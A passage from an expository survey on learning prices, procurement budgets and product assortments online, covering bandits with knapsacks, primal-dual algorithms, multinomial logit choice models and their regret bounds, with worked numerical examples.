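Experiments hurt the principal more in this model because they use up resources needed later. A buyer with a budget of 200 who tests a price of 0.5 on 100 willing suppliers spends a quarter of it. Slivkins notes that simply exploring first and then committing fails altogether when budgets are too small.

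### Why one price is not enough

Suppose a buyer has a budget of 200 and will meet 1,000 suppliers, each selling one item. Half of the suppliers have a cost of 0.1 and half have a cost of 0.5.

| Offer | Items bought | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to everyone | 500 | 50 |
| 0.4 to everyone | 500 | 200 |
| 0.5 to everyone until the money runs out | 400 | 200 |
| 0.5 to a random third and 0.1 to the rest | About 667 | About 200 |

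The buyer can get at most 500 items at any fixed price. An offer of 0.1 reaches every cheap supplier but leaves 150 of the budget unspent. Raising the offer to one supplier from 0.1 to 0.5 adds, on average, half an item and 0.45 in spending, so the remaining 150 pays for about 333 such increases, which add about 167 items.

The same thing happens in selling. Suppose 10,000 people visit a site that has 1,000 tickets. A hundred of them are fans who would pay $100, and the others would pay $10. Charging everyone $10 sells all the tickets for $10,000, and charging everyone $100 also brings in $10,000. If the seller offers $10 to a random 9% of visitors and $100 to the rest, it sells about 900 tickets at the low price and 91 at the high price, for about $18,100. This example uses a construction by Badanidiyuru and colleagues, in which a mixture of two prices earns nearly twice as much as the best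 single price.

Whether mixing prices helps depends on the curve of average revenue per visitor against the share of visitors who buy. If this curve always bends downwards, a single price is best, apart from the effects of luck. Mixing helps when the curve has a dent and the available stock per visitor falls inside it, because a mixture can reach any point on the straight line across the dent, which lies above the curve.

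The stronger benchmark from the first section is the best policy that can change its offer as resources run down. This policy is hard to find even for a principal who knows all the averages, because the best offer in each round depends on how much of every resource is left. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any efficient algorithm can compute it.

### The linear program behind the mixture

They replace it with a simpler problem in which every offer earns and uses exactly its average. Let r_x be the average reward from offer x, c_xi the average amount of resource i that it uses, and B_i the budget of that resource. The problem is to choose how many rounds n_x to give each offer:

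maximise n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + … + n_K r_K

subject to n_1 c_1i + n_2 c_2i + … + n_K c_Ki ≤ B_i for every resource i, with no n_x below zero.

An offer of 0.1 buys half an item on average and spends 0.05, while an offer of 0.5 buys one item and spends 0.5. If the buyer makes a offers at 0.1 and b offers at 0.5, it has to

maximise 0.5a + b

subject to a + b ≤ 1,000 and 0.05a + 0.5b ≤ 200.

The solution is a = 667 and b = 333, which buys 667 items. Some optimal solution uses no more offers than there are resources, so a buyer with one budget and a limited number of suppliers needs at most two prices.

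No policy's expected reward can exceed the value of this program. For any policy, let n_x be the expected number of rounds in which it makes offer x. The policy stays within its budgets, so these numbers satisfy the constraints, and its expected reward equals the sum in the first line.

Random variation makes the actual result slightly lower than the program's value. A buyer who picks the price at random for each supplier will buy about 658 items on average instead of 667, because spending varies and the money sometimes runs out early. Adjusting the offers as purchases are made recovers most of the shortfall. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) proves that a seller who knows the demand curve, solves the program once and then corrects its prices whenever stock departs from the plan loses only order log T.

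The program has a counterpart, called its dual, that assigns a value to each unit of a resource. In the example, one unit of money is worth 1.11 items and one supplier's visit is worth 0.44 items. With either price in the mixture, the buyer gets on average exactly as many items as the resources it uses are worth. With a price of 0.3, it gets half an item on average and spends 0.15, so it uses resources worth 0.44 + 0.17 = 0.61 items, which is 0.11 more than it gets. If the buyer knew these values, it could discard bad prices without searching through mixtures.

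### The primal-dual algorithm

PrimalDualBwK, one of two algorithms in the paper by Badanidiyuru and colleagues, learns the unit costs and the averages at the same time. It first rescales the resources so that each has budget B, the smallest of the original budgets.

1. Make each offer once, and set the unit cost of every resource to 1.
2. For each offer, compute a high estimate of its average reward and a low estimate of how much it uses of each resource. The margins shrink as the offer accumulates trials, as in UCB1.
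3. Multiply each resource estimate by that resource's unit cost and add them up. This is the estimated cost of the offer.
4. Make the offer with the highest ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost.
5. Multiply the unit cost of each resource by (1 + ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the low estimate of how much the offer used and ε = √(ln d / B).
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when any resource runs out.

The effect of step 5 is easiest to see if the buyer in the example already knows the averages. The smaller budget is 200, so the algorithm rescales time so that each round uses 0.2 units, and ε is about 0.06. Both unit costs start at 1. The price 0.1 then has a ratio of 0.5/(0.2 + 0.05) = 2, and 0.5 has a ratio of 1/(0.2 + 0.5) = 1.43, so the buyer offers 0.1. Each of these offers uses more rescaled time than money, so the unit cost of time rises faster. After about 81 offers it is twice that of money,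 and the two ratios are equal. From then on, one offer at 0.5 reverses the change that two offers at 0.1 make to the ratio between the unit costs, so the buyer settles into making one offer in three at 0.5 and the rest at 0.1, which is the optimal mixture. The buyer gets about 653 items in total and has about 12 of the budget left over.

The proof that the algorithm performs well has two parts. First, the optimal mixture uses at most its budget of each resource, so at any set of unit costs, some offer must have a ratio of reward to cost at least as high as the mixture's. The algorithm picks the offer with the highest ratio, so it does at least as well per unit of cost. Second, unit costs rise fastest for the most heavily used resource, which ensures that the algorithm's total cost is close to the full budget by the time a resource runs out. The algorithm therefore earns nearly the optimal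 reward.

Write OPT for the expected reward of the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

√(K × OPT) + OPT × √(K/B).

In the example, with K = 2, OPT = 667 and B = 200, the two terms are 37 and 67. When resources never run out, B equals T and the bound becomes the familiar √(KT). The term containing B matters more, because a principal may lose a fraction √(K/B) of the optimum. With ten prices and a budget of 1,000, that fraction is 10%.

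No algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. To prove this, Badanidiyuru and colleagues consider offers that all earn 1 per round and use one unit of a resource with some probability, slightly lower for one of them. The learner sees only about B units used before it must stop, or B/K for each offer. A count of that size varies by chance by about its square root, so the learner cannot detect a relative difference smaller than √(K/B). If it misses the best offer, it loses about that fraction of the optimum.

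Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, give a simpler method that can use almost any bandit algorithm as a component. Two learning algorithms play against each other. In every round one picks an offer and the other picks a resource, and the payoff is

1 + reward − (T/B) × amount used of that resource.

The first algorithm maximizes the payoff and the second minimizes it, so the second learns to pick whichever resource is running out fastest. Slivkins gives a regret bound of order (T/B)√(KT), ignoring logarithms, which is optimal if the budget grows in proportion to T. The bound is much weaker when stock is scarce. For 10,000 buyers, 1,000 items and ten prices, it is about 3,160, more than the seller could earn, while the primal-dual bound is about 200.

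Both results assume a steady population. Immorlica and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose the outcomes, no algorithm can keep regret small relative to the optimum, and algorithms can guarantee only a fraction of the optimum. A buyer with enough money for half the suppliers must either spend it now or wait for cheaper ones, and either choice may turn out badly wrong.

### Buying is not selling with the sign reversed

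The bounds above are for a fixed list of offers. A principal who can name any price has to choose a grid of prices first, as with unlimited stock. A good grid for selling is a bad one for buying, because the two problems differ in how much reward a price brings per unit of the scarce resource.

Rounding a price down by 0.01 costs the seller at most 0.01 per item sold, whether the price is 0.9 or 0.1. The lower price may sell the stock faster, but the seller can skip some buyers to slow sales down. A seller with B items who uses only prices on an evenly spaced grid with step ε therefore loses at most εB in revenue.

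A buyer gets 1/p items for each unit of money, and rounding up by the same 0.01 can have very different effects.

| Price rounded up | Items per unit of money before | Items per unit of money after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

To keep the rounding loss the same at every price, the grid needs even steps in 1/p. Badanidiyuru and colleagues use the prices 1/(1 + εj) for j = 0, 1, 2, …, which get closer together as they fall. The loss is again at most εB, but this grid has infinitely many prices near zero, so the buyer must also ignore every price below some minimum p₀.

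By ignoring prices below p₀, the buyer loses at most p₀T²/B items. If it offers p₀ where it would have offered less, it spends at most p₀ more per round, or p₀T in total. It can recover this money by making fewer offers above B/T. At those prices a unit of money buys fewer than T/B items, so the buyer loses at most p₀T × T/B items.

The rest is a matter of balancing the losses.

- *Selling.* There are about 1/ε prices, and revenue is at most B, so learning costs about √(B/ε). Adding the rounding loss εB gives the smallest total at ε = B^(−1/3), and the regret is of order B^(2/3).
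- *Buying.* There are up to 1/(εp₀) prices, and the buyer can buy up to T items, so learning costs about T/√(εp₀B). Adding εB and p₀T²/B gives the smallest total when all three losses are equal, and the regret is of order T/B^(1/4).

Here is the comparison for T = 10,000 and B = 2,500, ignoring logarithms and constants.

| | Selling 2,500 items | Buying with a budget of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per unit of resource at price p | p | 1/p |
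| Prices in the grid | About 14, evenly spaced | About 50, half of them below 0.07 |
| Regret | B^(2/3) = 184 | T/B^(1/4) = 1,414 |
| Most the principal could gain | 2,500 in revenue | 10,000 items |

The procurement guarantee is weaker when suppliers' costs are higher, because the buyer gets 10,000 items only if nearly everyone will sell for 0.25 or less. If every supplier's cost is 0.5, the optimum is 5,000 items, and a loss of 1,414 is 28% of that. If all costs are close to 1, the loss is 57% of the optimum. For selling, the bound matches the lower bound that Babaioff and colleagues proved. Badanidiyuru and colleagues have no such lower bound for procurement, so part of the gap between buying and selling may come from the method of proof.

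### Has the procurement rate improved?

Several later papers prove better results for procurement, but they add assumptions or use a different measure of success. None of those described here lowers the T/B^(1/4) rate for arbitrary cost distributions.

The first group gives faster rates for particular markets. Flajolet and Jaillet (2015), in *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, obtain regret that grows only with the logarithm of the initial budget in several cases, including procurement and limited-stock pricing. The constants depend on the unknown distribution, so the bound can be very large when two mixtures are almost equally good. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) proves a logarithmic bound for two resources and a lower bound of order √T for more than two. The logarithmic bound covers a buyer with one budget, since time is the other resource, but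 it grows in proportion to the number of prices. This is a serious drawback for a grid that needs many low prices.

Other researchers guarantee a fraction of the optimum. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Singer did this for posted-price procurement in 2012, but Badanidiyuru and colleagues put the constant at tens of thousands or more, so the guaranteed purchase could be less than a ten-thousandth of the best possible one. Such a guarantee is still meaningful when the optimum is below T/B^(1/4), where the regret bound guarantees nothing. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) settled the main question that the 2012 paper left open. It gives a randomised posted-price method that secures a constant fraction of the optimum, so posted prices are as powerful as sealed bids up to a constant factor. It leaves better constants to future work.

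This line of research also allows items to differ in value, so that another photograph of the same street adds less than the first. *Repeated Descent* (2026) extends the constant-fraction guarantee to cases where an extra item can reduce the total value, provided that suppliers arrive in random order. For a broader class of valuations, in which the total is the largest of several additive scores, it proves that no online method can guarantee a constant fraction, although methods that see all the suppliers at once can.

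A buyer can also learn faster if it knows something about each supplier. *Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models* (2025) studies a buyer who pays workers to label data or answer expert questions, with a separate budget for each episode, such as a month. The chance that a worker accepts is given by a linear formula in the worker's features and the price, or by a transformed version of one. The formula is the same in every episode, so what the buyer learns in one month still helps in the next, when it has a new budget. Overspending on early experiments does less harm than it would with a single budget, because the buyer loses only part of one month's purchases. The result depends on the formula being right.

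For selling, the rate falls to √T if the linear program's solution is *nondegenerate*, which roughly means that a small change in stock does not change which resources run out. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* achieves this rate by testing prices for a short period and then using the prices that look best. The paper also considers a seller who, like the bank in the previous section, starts with a reliable estimate of demand at one price. Under further conditions on the demand curves, this seller can adjust its prices without estimating how demand responds to them.

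### Several products

The number of possible price lists grows quickly with the number of products. Three products with ten possible prices each give 1,000 price lists. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give a regret bound of order d√(BK) for d products with B units of each and K price lists. With 1,000 units of each product, the bound in this example is 3,000, which is the most the seller could earn. If each buyer values the products independently of one another and can buy any of them, the seller can instead run a separate algorithm for each product, which lowers the bound to dB^(2/3), or 300.

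The problem is harder when products share resources. An airline that sells a connecting flight uses up a seat on each leg, so selling too many cheap connections can block more profitable direct passengers. The primal-dual algorithm accounts for this by raising the unit cost of a seat on a busy leg. If stock and time both grow by a factor g, its regret bound grows by a factor of √g for a fixed set of price lists, compared with g^(2/3) for an earlier method by Besbes and Zeevi. But Badanidiyuru and colleagues found no general way to choose a good grid of price lists for several products, so their bound compares the seller only with the best policy that uses the chosen lists.

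### Limits on price changes

In the procurement example, the primal-dual algorithm changes its price about 600 times in 1,000 offers, which a shop with printed labels could not do. A buyer who knows the averages needs only one change, because the linear program depends on how often each price is offered and not on the order. The buyer can offer 0.5 to the first 333 suppliers and 0.1 to the rest, as long as the population is steady and no supplier can choose when to arrive.

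A principal who has to learn the averages needs more changes, but not many. Suppose a seller has unlimited stock and a short list of prices. In each stage, it posts every remaining price for one long stretch, then drops the prices that are clearly worse than the best. Once each price has had about n buyers, the seller knows each price's average revenue to within about 1/√n, so any price it keeps is worse than the best by at most about 1/√n per buyer. If the next stage has n′ buyers, the seller loses at most about n′/√n in that stage compared with posting the best price throughout.

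The total loss is smallest when the loss is the same in every stage. If that loss is R, the first stage has about R buyers, the second R^(3/2) and the third R^(7/4). With two stages, T is about R^(3/2), so R is about T^(2/3), the exploring-first rate. Each further stage brings the rate closer to √T. The table is for ten prices and leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of prices.

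| Stages | Regret grows like | At T = 10,000 | Price changes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 | 20 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 | 30 |
| No limit | √T | 100 | Up to one per buyer |

Thirty price changes bring most of the benefit of changing the price for every buyer. With limited stock, the seller needs at least one more change, because the best final plan may need two prices. The seller must also keep the early stages short enough to leave stock for the last stage.

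### Aiming for a target

A principal may care more about reaching a set target than about getting as much as possible. For instance, a retailer may want products to be available 90% to 95% of the time and see little value in going higher. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) study this goal in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*. Their measure adds up each round's shortfall below the target, without letting good rounds make up for bad ones.

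If the target in the procurement example is 0.6 items per supplier, the buyer can reach it by offering 0.5 to between 20% and 33% of suppliers. The buyer would get too few items with a smaller share and overspend with a larger one. A range of acceptable mixtures is easier to find than the single best one, and it leaves room for error in the estimates.

The algorithm of Feng and colleagues holds back a small part of the budget as a reserve against bad luck. It then runs any standard bandits-with-knapsacks algorithm for a while and computes the average mixture of offers that algorithm used. It keeps using this mixture as long as it can be confident from the data that the reward is above the target and spending is within budget. If either condition fails, it starts another, longer round of learning.

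If the target is achievable with some room to spare and the budget grows in proportion to T, the total expected shortfall stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. If the target is out of reach, ordinary regret still grows at nearly the same rate as that of the standard algorithm. In simulations of a seller with one product, limited stock and linear demand, the shortfall levelled off for achievable targets, whether stock was scarce or plentiful. For unachievable targets, ordinary regret was similar to that of the algorithm on which the method is based.

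## Choosing which products to offer together

A shop that shows several similar products at once learns which one each customer chooses, as well as whether they buy. An employer who offers workers a menu of contracts learns in the same way. But the products also compete with each other, so adding a cheap laptop beside an expensive one wins some customers who would have left and loses some sales of the expensive one.

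The *assortment problem* is to choose the set of products that earns the most per customer. The seller has N products at fixed prices, can usually show at most K of them at a time, and does not know how attractive each one is. Sellers often have to learn this while selling. *MNL-Bandit* (Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of fast fashion, where a product may be on sale too briefly for a separate study of demand.

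### The multinomial logit model

The most widely used model of these choices is the *multinomial logit* model. Each product i has an attraction v_i, and leaving without buying has attraction 1. A customer who sees the set S picks product i with probability

v_i / (1 + sum of v_j over all products j in S).

The formula assumes that each customer values every option at an average amount plus a random personal taste, and picks the option they value most. If the tastes are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula holds with v_i equal to the exponential of option i's average value.

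Suppose a product sells at 10 and has an attraction of 1. The seller considers adding a second product, also with an attraction of 1.

| Products shown | Customers who buy each product | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 alone | 1/2 | 5.00 |
| 10 and 6 | 1/3 | 5.33 |
| 10 and 4 | 1/3 | 4.67 |

A third of the customers buy the second product. Under the logit model, they are drawn proportionally from the other options, so without the second product half of them would have bought the first and half would have left. They would have brought in 5 each on average, so the second product is worth adding only if its price is above 5.

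The same argument works for any set. Let R be the current expected revenue per customer, r the price of the new product and q the probability that a customer picks it. The other customers still earn the seller R on average, so the new revenue is

(1 − q)R + qr.

This is higher than R exactly when r is higher than R. The product's attraction affects only the size of the gain or loss.

A seller with room for everything can therefore start with the most expensive product and keep adding the next most expensive as long as its price is above the current revenue. The best set contains every product priced above a cutoff equal to the best revenue, which is 5.33 for products priced at 10, 6 and 4. Chen, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Dynamic Assortment Planning Under Uncapacitated Multinomial Logit Models*, note that this classical result cuts the number of candidate sets from 2^N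 to N.

When the seller can offer only a limited number of products, the best ones to offer may not be those with the highest prices. Suppose the seller has room for only one product. A product priced at 10 with an attraction of 0.2 earns 1.67 per customer, while one priced at 6 with an attraction of 1 earns 3. The seller should show the cheaper one, although it would show both if it had room for two.

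If the seller can offer at most K products and knows their attractions, it can find the best set quickly. Rearranging the revenue formula shows that a set earns at least B per customer exactly when its products' scores v_i(r_i − B) add up to at least B. So the seller picks a value of B, takes up to K products with the highest positive scores, and adds up those scores. It raises or lowers B until the total equals B.

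### Too many sets to try one by one

A seller who does not know the attractions could treat each set as an arm and run the UCB rule, but there are far too many sets. With 20 products and four places, there are 4,845 sets of four. If the highest price is 1, the general regret bound of order √(number of arms × T) gives about 6,960 for 10,000 customers, whose total revenue is at most 10,000. With 100 products and five places, there are 75 million sets, so a million customers are too few to try each set even once.

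Treating each product as an arm also fails, because a product's sales rate depends on what else is in the set, so the seller cannot average it over different sets. In the example above, half the customers buy the product at 10 when it is alone, but only a third buy it when there is a second product.

### The epoch method

Agrawal and colleagues solve this by having the seller show the same set to one customer after another until somebody buys nothing. The seller counts how many units of each product it sells during this run of customers, called an *epoch*.

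The average number of units of product i sold in an epoch is exactly v_i, whatever else is in the set. Among customers who don't buy another product, the odds of buying product i rather than nothing are v_i to 1, and the epoch ends at the first customer who buys nothing. A product with an attraction of 0.5 therefore sells, on average, one unit for every two customers who buy nothing, or half a unit per epoch.

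A product with an attraction of 1 sells one unit per epoch on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so after 200 epochs the seller knows its attraction to within about 0.1. If the set contains one other product with an attraction of 1, 200 epochs take about 600 customers, and the seller learns about both products from them.

The full method combines these counts with optimism, as in the UCB rule.

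1. Set a high estimate of 1 for every product's attraction.
2. Find the set of at most K products that would earn the most if the high estimates were true.
3. Show this set until a customer buys nothing.
4. For each product in the set, update v̄, its average sales per epoch over the n epochs that included it.
5. Set the product's new high estimate to v̄ + √(48 v̄ L / n) + 48 L / n, where L = ln(√N × ℓ + 1) and ℓ is the number of epochs so far.
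6. Go back to step 2.

Overestimating the attraction of products does not make the seller overlook the best set. Every product in that set is priced at or above what the set earns per customer, since otherwise the seller would earn more by dropping it. Overestimating these products therefore cannot make the best set look worse. Overestimates can make other sets look worse than they are. For example, overestimating the attraction of the product priced at 4 lowers the estimated earnings of the set containing the products priced at 10 and 4.

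With prices of at most 1, the regret is of order √(NT log NT), plus a smaller term. A rough argument explains the N. After product i has appeared in n epochs, the error in its estimated attraction is about √(v_i/n), and the loss in an epoch is at most about the sum of these errors over the products in the set. If product i appears in n_i epochs, its errors add up to about 2√(v_i n_i). Here v_i n_i is the expected number of units of product i sold, and total sales cannot exceed T. The sum of the square roots is largest when every product sells T/N units, which gives 2N√(T/N) = 2√(NT), regardless of the number of places K.

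This bound assumes that no product is more attractive than leaving without buying, which is plausible for online shops, where most visitors buy nothing. Without the assumption, the method needs a short period of forced exploration, and the main term grows by a factor of √B, where B is the highest attraction, so it doubles if the most attractive product is four times as attractive as leaving.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran simulations with ten products, four places, equal prices and a million customers. Four products had an attraction of 0.25 + ε and the other six had 0.25. They compared the epoch method with Sauré and Zeevi's earlier method, which explores for a preset period and then commits to one set. The table shows how often the earlier method committed to the best set in 100 runs.

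| ε | Runs that found the best set |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

Each wrong commitment costs the seller money on every later customer. The earlier method had lower regret than the epoch method only at ε = 0.25. The earlier method also requires the seller to know in advance how far apart the best two sets are, which sellers rarely do. The epoch method's regret grew more slowly than the number of customers in all four cases, but its bonuses are very conservative. With ten products, a product that has sold 0.25 units per epoch over 1,000 epochs still gets a bonus of about 0.70.

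### How the limit on places affects learning

If the seller can show at most a quarter of its products at a time, no method can improve on regret of order √(NT), except by logarithmic factors. Chen and Wang (2017) prove this in *A Note on a Tight Lower Bound for MNL-Bandit Assortment Selection Models* with a catalogue where every price is 1. K products have an attraction of (1 + ε)/K and the rest have 1/K, so the seller has to find the K slightly more attractive products.

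Showing each customer more products does not help a seller learn which ones are better. If each of T customers sees K of the N products, each product is seen by about TK/N customers on average, which grows with K. But a customer who sees a product buys it with a probability of only about 1/(2K), so each one reveals information of order ε²/K about it. The K cancels, leaving about Tε²/N per product, which is too little to identify the better products if ε is below about √(N/T). A seller who misses them loses about ε per customer, or about √(NT) in total when ε is near that threshold. For 100 products and 10,000 customers, that is about 1,000, ignoring a constant that is small in the proof.

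A seller with room for every product can do much better. Chen, Wang and Zhou use the fact that one price cutoff then determines the best set. Let F(θ) be the expected revenue from showing every product priced at θ or more. F(θ) is at least θ if the cutoff is too low and at most θ if it is too high, so the seller can tell which side it is on by comparing its revenue with the cutoff. For example, with products priced at 10, 6 and 4, all with an attraction of 1, a cutoff of 8 earns 5 and is too high, while a cutoff of 3 also earns 5 and is too low.

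Their method keeps an interval that should contain the best cutoff and tests the cutoff two-thirds of the way up. If the revenue is clearly below the tested cutoff, the seller discards the top third of the interval. Otherwise, the seller discards the bottom third, because if the best cutoff were there, the revenue would have been detectably below the tested cutoff. During the test, the seller also keeps showing the set for the lower end of the interval, which limits losses.

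The regret is of order √T however many products there are, and no method can achieve a lower order. The seller never estimates the individual attractions. With 1,000 products and a million customers, √T is 1,000 and √(NT) is about 31,600. Learning is therefore much slower on a phone screen that fits only a few products than on a page with room for the whole catalogue.

### Using product and customer features

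A seller with 10,000 products and a limited screen needs far more data to learn each attraction separately. The usual remedy is to use features of the products and customers, as in pricing, but here the features determine the attraction:

v = exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d).

The seller then only needs to learn the d weights θ. Each sale gives it information about every product with similar features, and it can estimate the attraction of a new product before anyone has bought it.

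Lee and Oh (2024) proved a bound of order d√T for this problem, with a matching lower bound. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL*, get a bound of order √(dT log N), which improves the dependence on d as long as N is small compared with 2^d (about a million for 20 features). Earlier bounds of this form also contained a factor that could become very large if customers rarely chose some of the products.

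The table shows these rates for 20 features, 10,000 products and a million customers, without constants or other logarithmic factors.

| Method | Regret grows like | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learning each product separately | √(NT) | 100,000 |
| Lee and Oh | d√T | 20,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | √(dT ln N) | 13,600 |

The figures assume that the features fully explain the attractions. If two products have the same features but customers prefer one of them for another reason, such as a better photograph, the seller will keep treating them as equally attractive.

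### Choosing products and prices together

Most online shops can change prices as well as products. Erginbas, Courtade and Ramchandran (2025), in *Online Assortment and Price Optimization Under Contextual Choice Models*, let the attraction fall with the price:

v_i = exp(a_i − b_i p_i).

The base value a_i and the price sensitivity b_i both depend on the features through unknown weights.

The best prices have a simple form. If B is the highest revenue per customer that the seller can achieve, the best price of each product in the set is

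p_i = B + 1/b_i.

Suppose a seller has one product with a = 2 and b = 1. At a price of 2, its attraction is exp(0) = 1, so half the customers buy it and the revenue per customer is 1. This satisfies the formula, since 1 + 1/1 = 2. If the seller adds a second product with the same a and b, the best price for each rises to about 2.37 and the revenue per customer to 1.37. The seller can charge more because some customers who turn down one product buy the other.

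All these prices are above B, so by the revenue rule every product raises revenue. A seller who can set prices freely has no reason to leave out a product except lack of space.

Learning prices and product sets together is harder because the seller needs an optimistic estimate of each product's attraction at every possible price. Adding prices to an earlier method for choosing sets would multiply the regret bound by as much as K^(2+1/L₀), where K is the number of places and L₀ is the lowest price sensitivity of any product. With five places and L₀ = 0.5, this factor is 625.

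Erginbas and colleagues avoid this factor by estimating the weights more sharply. Their regret is of order d√(KT)/L₀, and they prove a lower bound of order d√T/L₀. Dividing by L₀ makes sense because the best price rises when customers are less sensitive to price, so each mistake loses more revenue. Zhang and colleagues improve the upper bound to order √(dT log N)/L₀ for weights of bounded size. With 20 features, five places and 10,000 products, this is about a third of Erginbas and colleagues' upper bound, ignoring constants.

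Under the logit formula, customers consider every product, whatever its price. *Dynamic Assortment Selection and Pricing with Censored Preference Feedback* (Kim and Oh, 2025) studies customers who first rule out overpriced products and then choose among the rest. The seller sees what a customer buys but not which products they ruled out. The regret bound still grows like √T, but with a factor of d^(3/2) instead of d, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that factor is about 4.5 times larger. The bound does not depend on a minimum price sensitivity.

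### Learning from past sales and other markets

Some sellers cannot experiment on live customers and have to choose products and prices using old sales records. Optimism works badly for them because they get no chance to correct an overestimate. Zhang and colleagues choose the set and prices that look best under low estimates, so the seller avoids products and prices for which it has little evidence.

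The records do not need to include the best set. An earlier method, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Dong and others, needed many past customers to have seen exactly that set. A later result, for fixed prices and no features, requires only that each product in the best set has appeared often enough across the sets offered. With K places to fill, the loss per customer is of order K/√n, where n is the number of appearances of the least shown of these products. For five places, 10,000 appearances and prices of at most 1, the loss is about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues extend this approach to features and changing prices. Their guarantee depends on how much information the records contain about the best products near their best prices.

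A retailer entering a new city may have current sales data from other cities, but customers there may have different tastes. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Joint Assortment-Pricing under Cross-Market Heterogeneity*, assume that the new market differs from H other markets in at most s₀ of the weights, without the seller knowing which ones. Their algorithm first fits the weights to the pooled data from the other markets. It then corrects them using sales in the new market, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. Leaving out logarithms, the regret is of order

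d√(T/(1 + H)) + s₀√T.

With 20 features, four differing weights and 10,000 customers, this bound is about 2,000 for a seller with no other data, 1,400 with data from three other markets and 1,070 with data from eight. The second term, 400 here, stays the same however many markets supply data, because their data can't be used to learn the weights that differ in the new city. Chen, Chen and Zhang prove a lower bound with the same dependence on H, s₀ and T, but the upper and lower bounds still differ in their dependence on d.

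In simulations with 2,000 customers and up to five other markets, regret fell with each added market. Pooling all the data without a correction did worse than the corrected method, especially when more weights differed between markets. The simulated markets differed in only a few weights, so the results are weak evidence about cities where tastes differ slightly in many ways.

### Red buses and blue buses

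The best-known objection to the logit model is an example about commuting. Half the commuters in a city drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The logit model predicts that cars, red buses and blue buses will each carry a third of the commuters, because it keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers fixed. But nobody has a reason to stop driving, so half the commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each colour of bus.

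The model assumes that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on the other options. This assumption is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The epoch method also relies on it, because otherwise a product's average sales per epoch would depend on the other products offered.

Near-duplicates are common in shops. Suppose half the customers buy a red mug priced at 10 when it is the only product offered. The seller then adds a blue mug at 6, identical except for its colour, which customers don't care about. The revenue rule predicts that revenue per customer will rise from 5 to 5.33. But every mug buyer now chooses the cheaper one, so revenue falls to 3 unless the low price attracts new buyers. Five customers in six would have to buy the blue mug to bring revenue back to 5.

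The seller may never discover the mistake. Suppose both mugs are priced at 10, the shop has room to show two products, and the seller could also show a poster priced at 7 with an attraction of 0.8.

| Products shown | Revenue, if customers ignore colour | Revenue the seller expects after showing both mugs many times |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug and blue mug | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Red mug and poster | 5.57 | 4.61 |

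When both mugs are in the shop, each sells half a unit per epoch, so the seller estimates an attraction of 0.5 for each. These estimates give the right revenue for the two mugs but too little for one mug and the poster. Showing the poster now and then will not fix this, because a mug's estimate is an average of 0.5 from epochs with both mugs and 1 from epochs with only one, and for any estimate in that range the seller calculates that the two mugs earn more. The seller loses 0.57 per customer, or about a tenth of the best revenue, and more sales do not correct the error, just as they do not correct a wrong demand curve that fits perfectly at the price the seller charges.

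The seller can detect the problem by comparing a product's average sales per epoch across different sets. Under the logit model, these averages should be equal. Here the red mug averages one unit per epoch without the blue mug and half a unit with it.

### Richer choice models

The *nested logit* model puts similar products into groups. If the attractions of the products shown from a group add up to V, the group counts as a single option with attraction V^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Customers who choose the group then pick each product with probability proportional to its attraction. For the two mugs, V is 2. If γ is 1, the model is the ordinary logit and 67% of customers buy a mug. The share falls to 59% if γ is 0.5 and to 50% if γ is 0, as in the story.

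The seller has to know which products belong together, and the epoch counts become less useful. A group still sells V^γ units per epoch whatever the other groups contain, but each product's count now depends on which other products from its group are in the set. Relying only on the counts would therefore require a separate estimate for every combination within a group. Twenty products form 75 such combinations in five groups of four, and 2,046 in two groups of ten. If regret grew with the square root of the number of combinations, it would be about two and ten times as high, respectively, as with 20 separate products. Fitting the attractions and one γ per group directly leaves only 25 numbers to learn with five groups, but the seller then loses the simple unbiased counts.

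Agrawal and colleagues also list the Markov chain model, in which a customer whose first choice is missing moves on to another product or leaves. This model can represent customers who want the blue mug but nearly always switch to the red one when the blue one is missing. But it has a switching probability for every pair of products, or about 400 for 20 products. A seller who assumed nothing about choices would again have to learn about each of the 4,845 sets of four separately, and its regret would be of order √(4,845T), about 16 times √(20T).

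The *mixed logit* model assumes that there are several types of customers, each with its own attractions. Suppose half the customers never buy mugs and the other half give each mug an attraction of 100. Then 49.5% of customers buy when one mug is in the shop and 49.8% when both are, so adding the blue mug barely increases sales. The seller sees the purchase but not the customer's type. Finding the best set is also computationally hard, even with two types and known attractions. If customer features such as past purchases or search terms reveal the type, the seller can avoid much of these difficulties by using an ordinary logit model for each customer, and can learn at the rates for features given above.

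## Paying for results when effort cannot be seen

Unlike a seller, who can see whether a buyer bought, an employer often cannot see how hard a salesperson worked. The employer can only pay for sales, and has to choose payments that make extra work worthwhile for the salesperson.

### The hidden-action model

The survey by Dütting and colleagues describes the standard model as follows.

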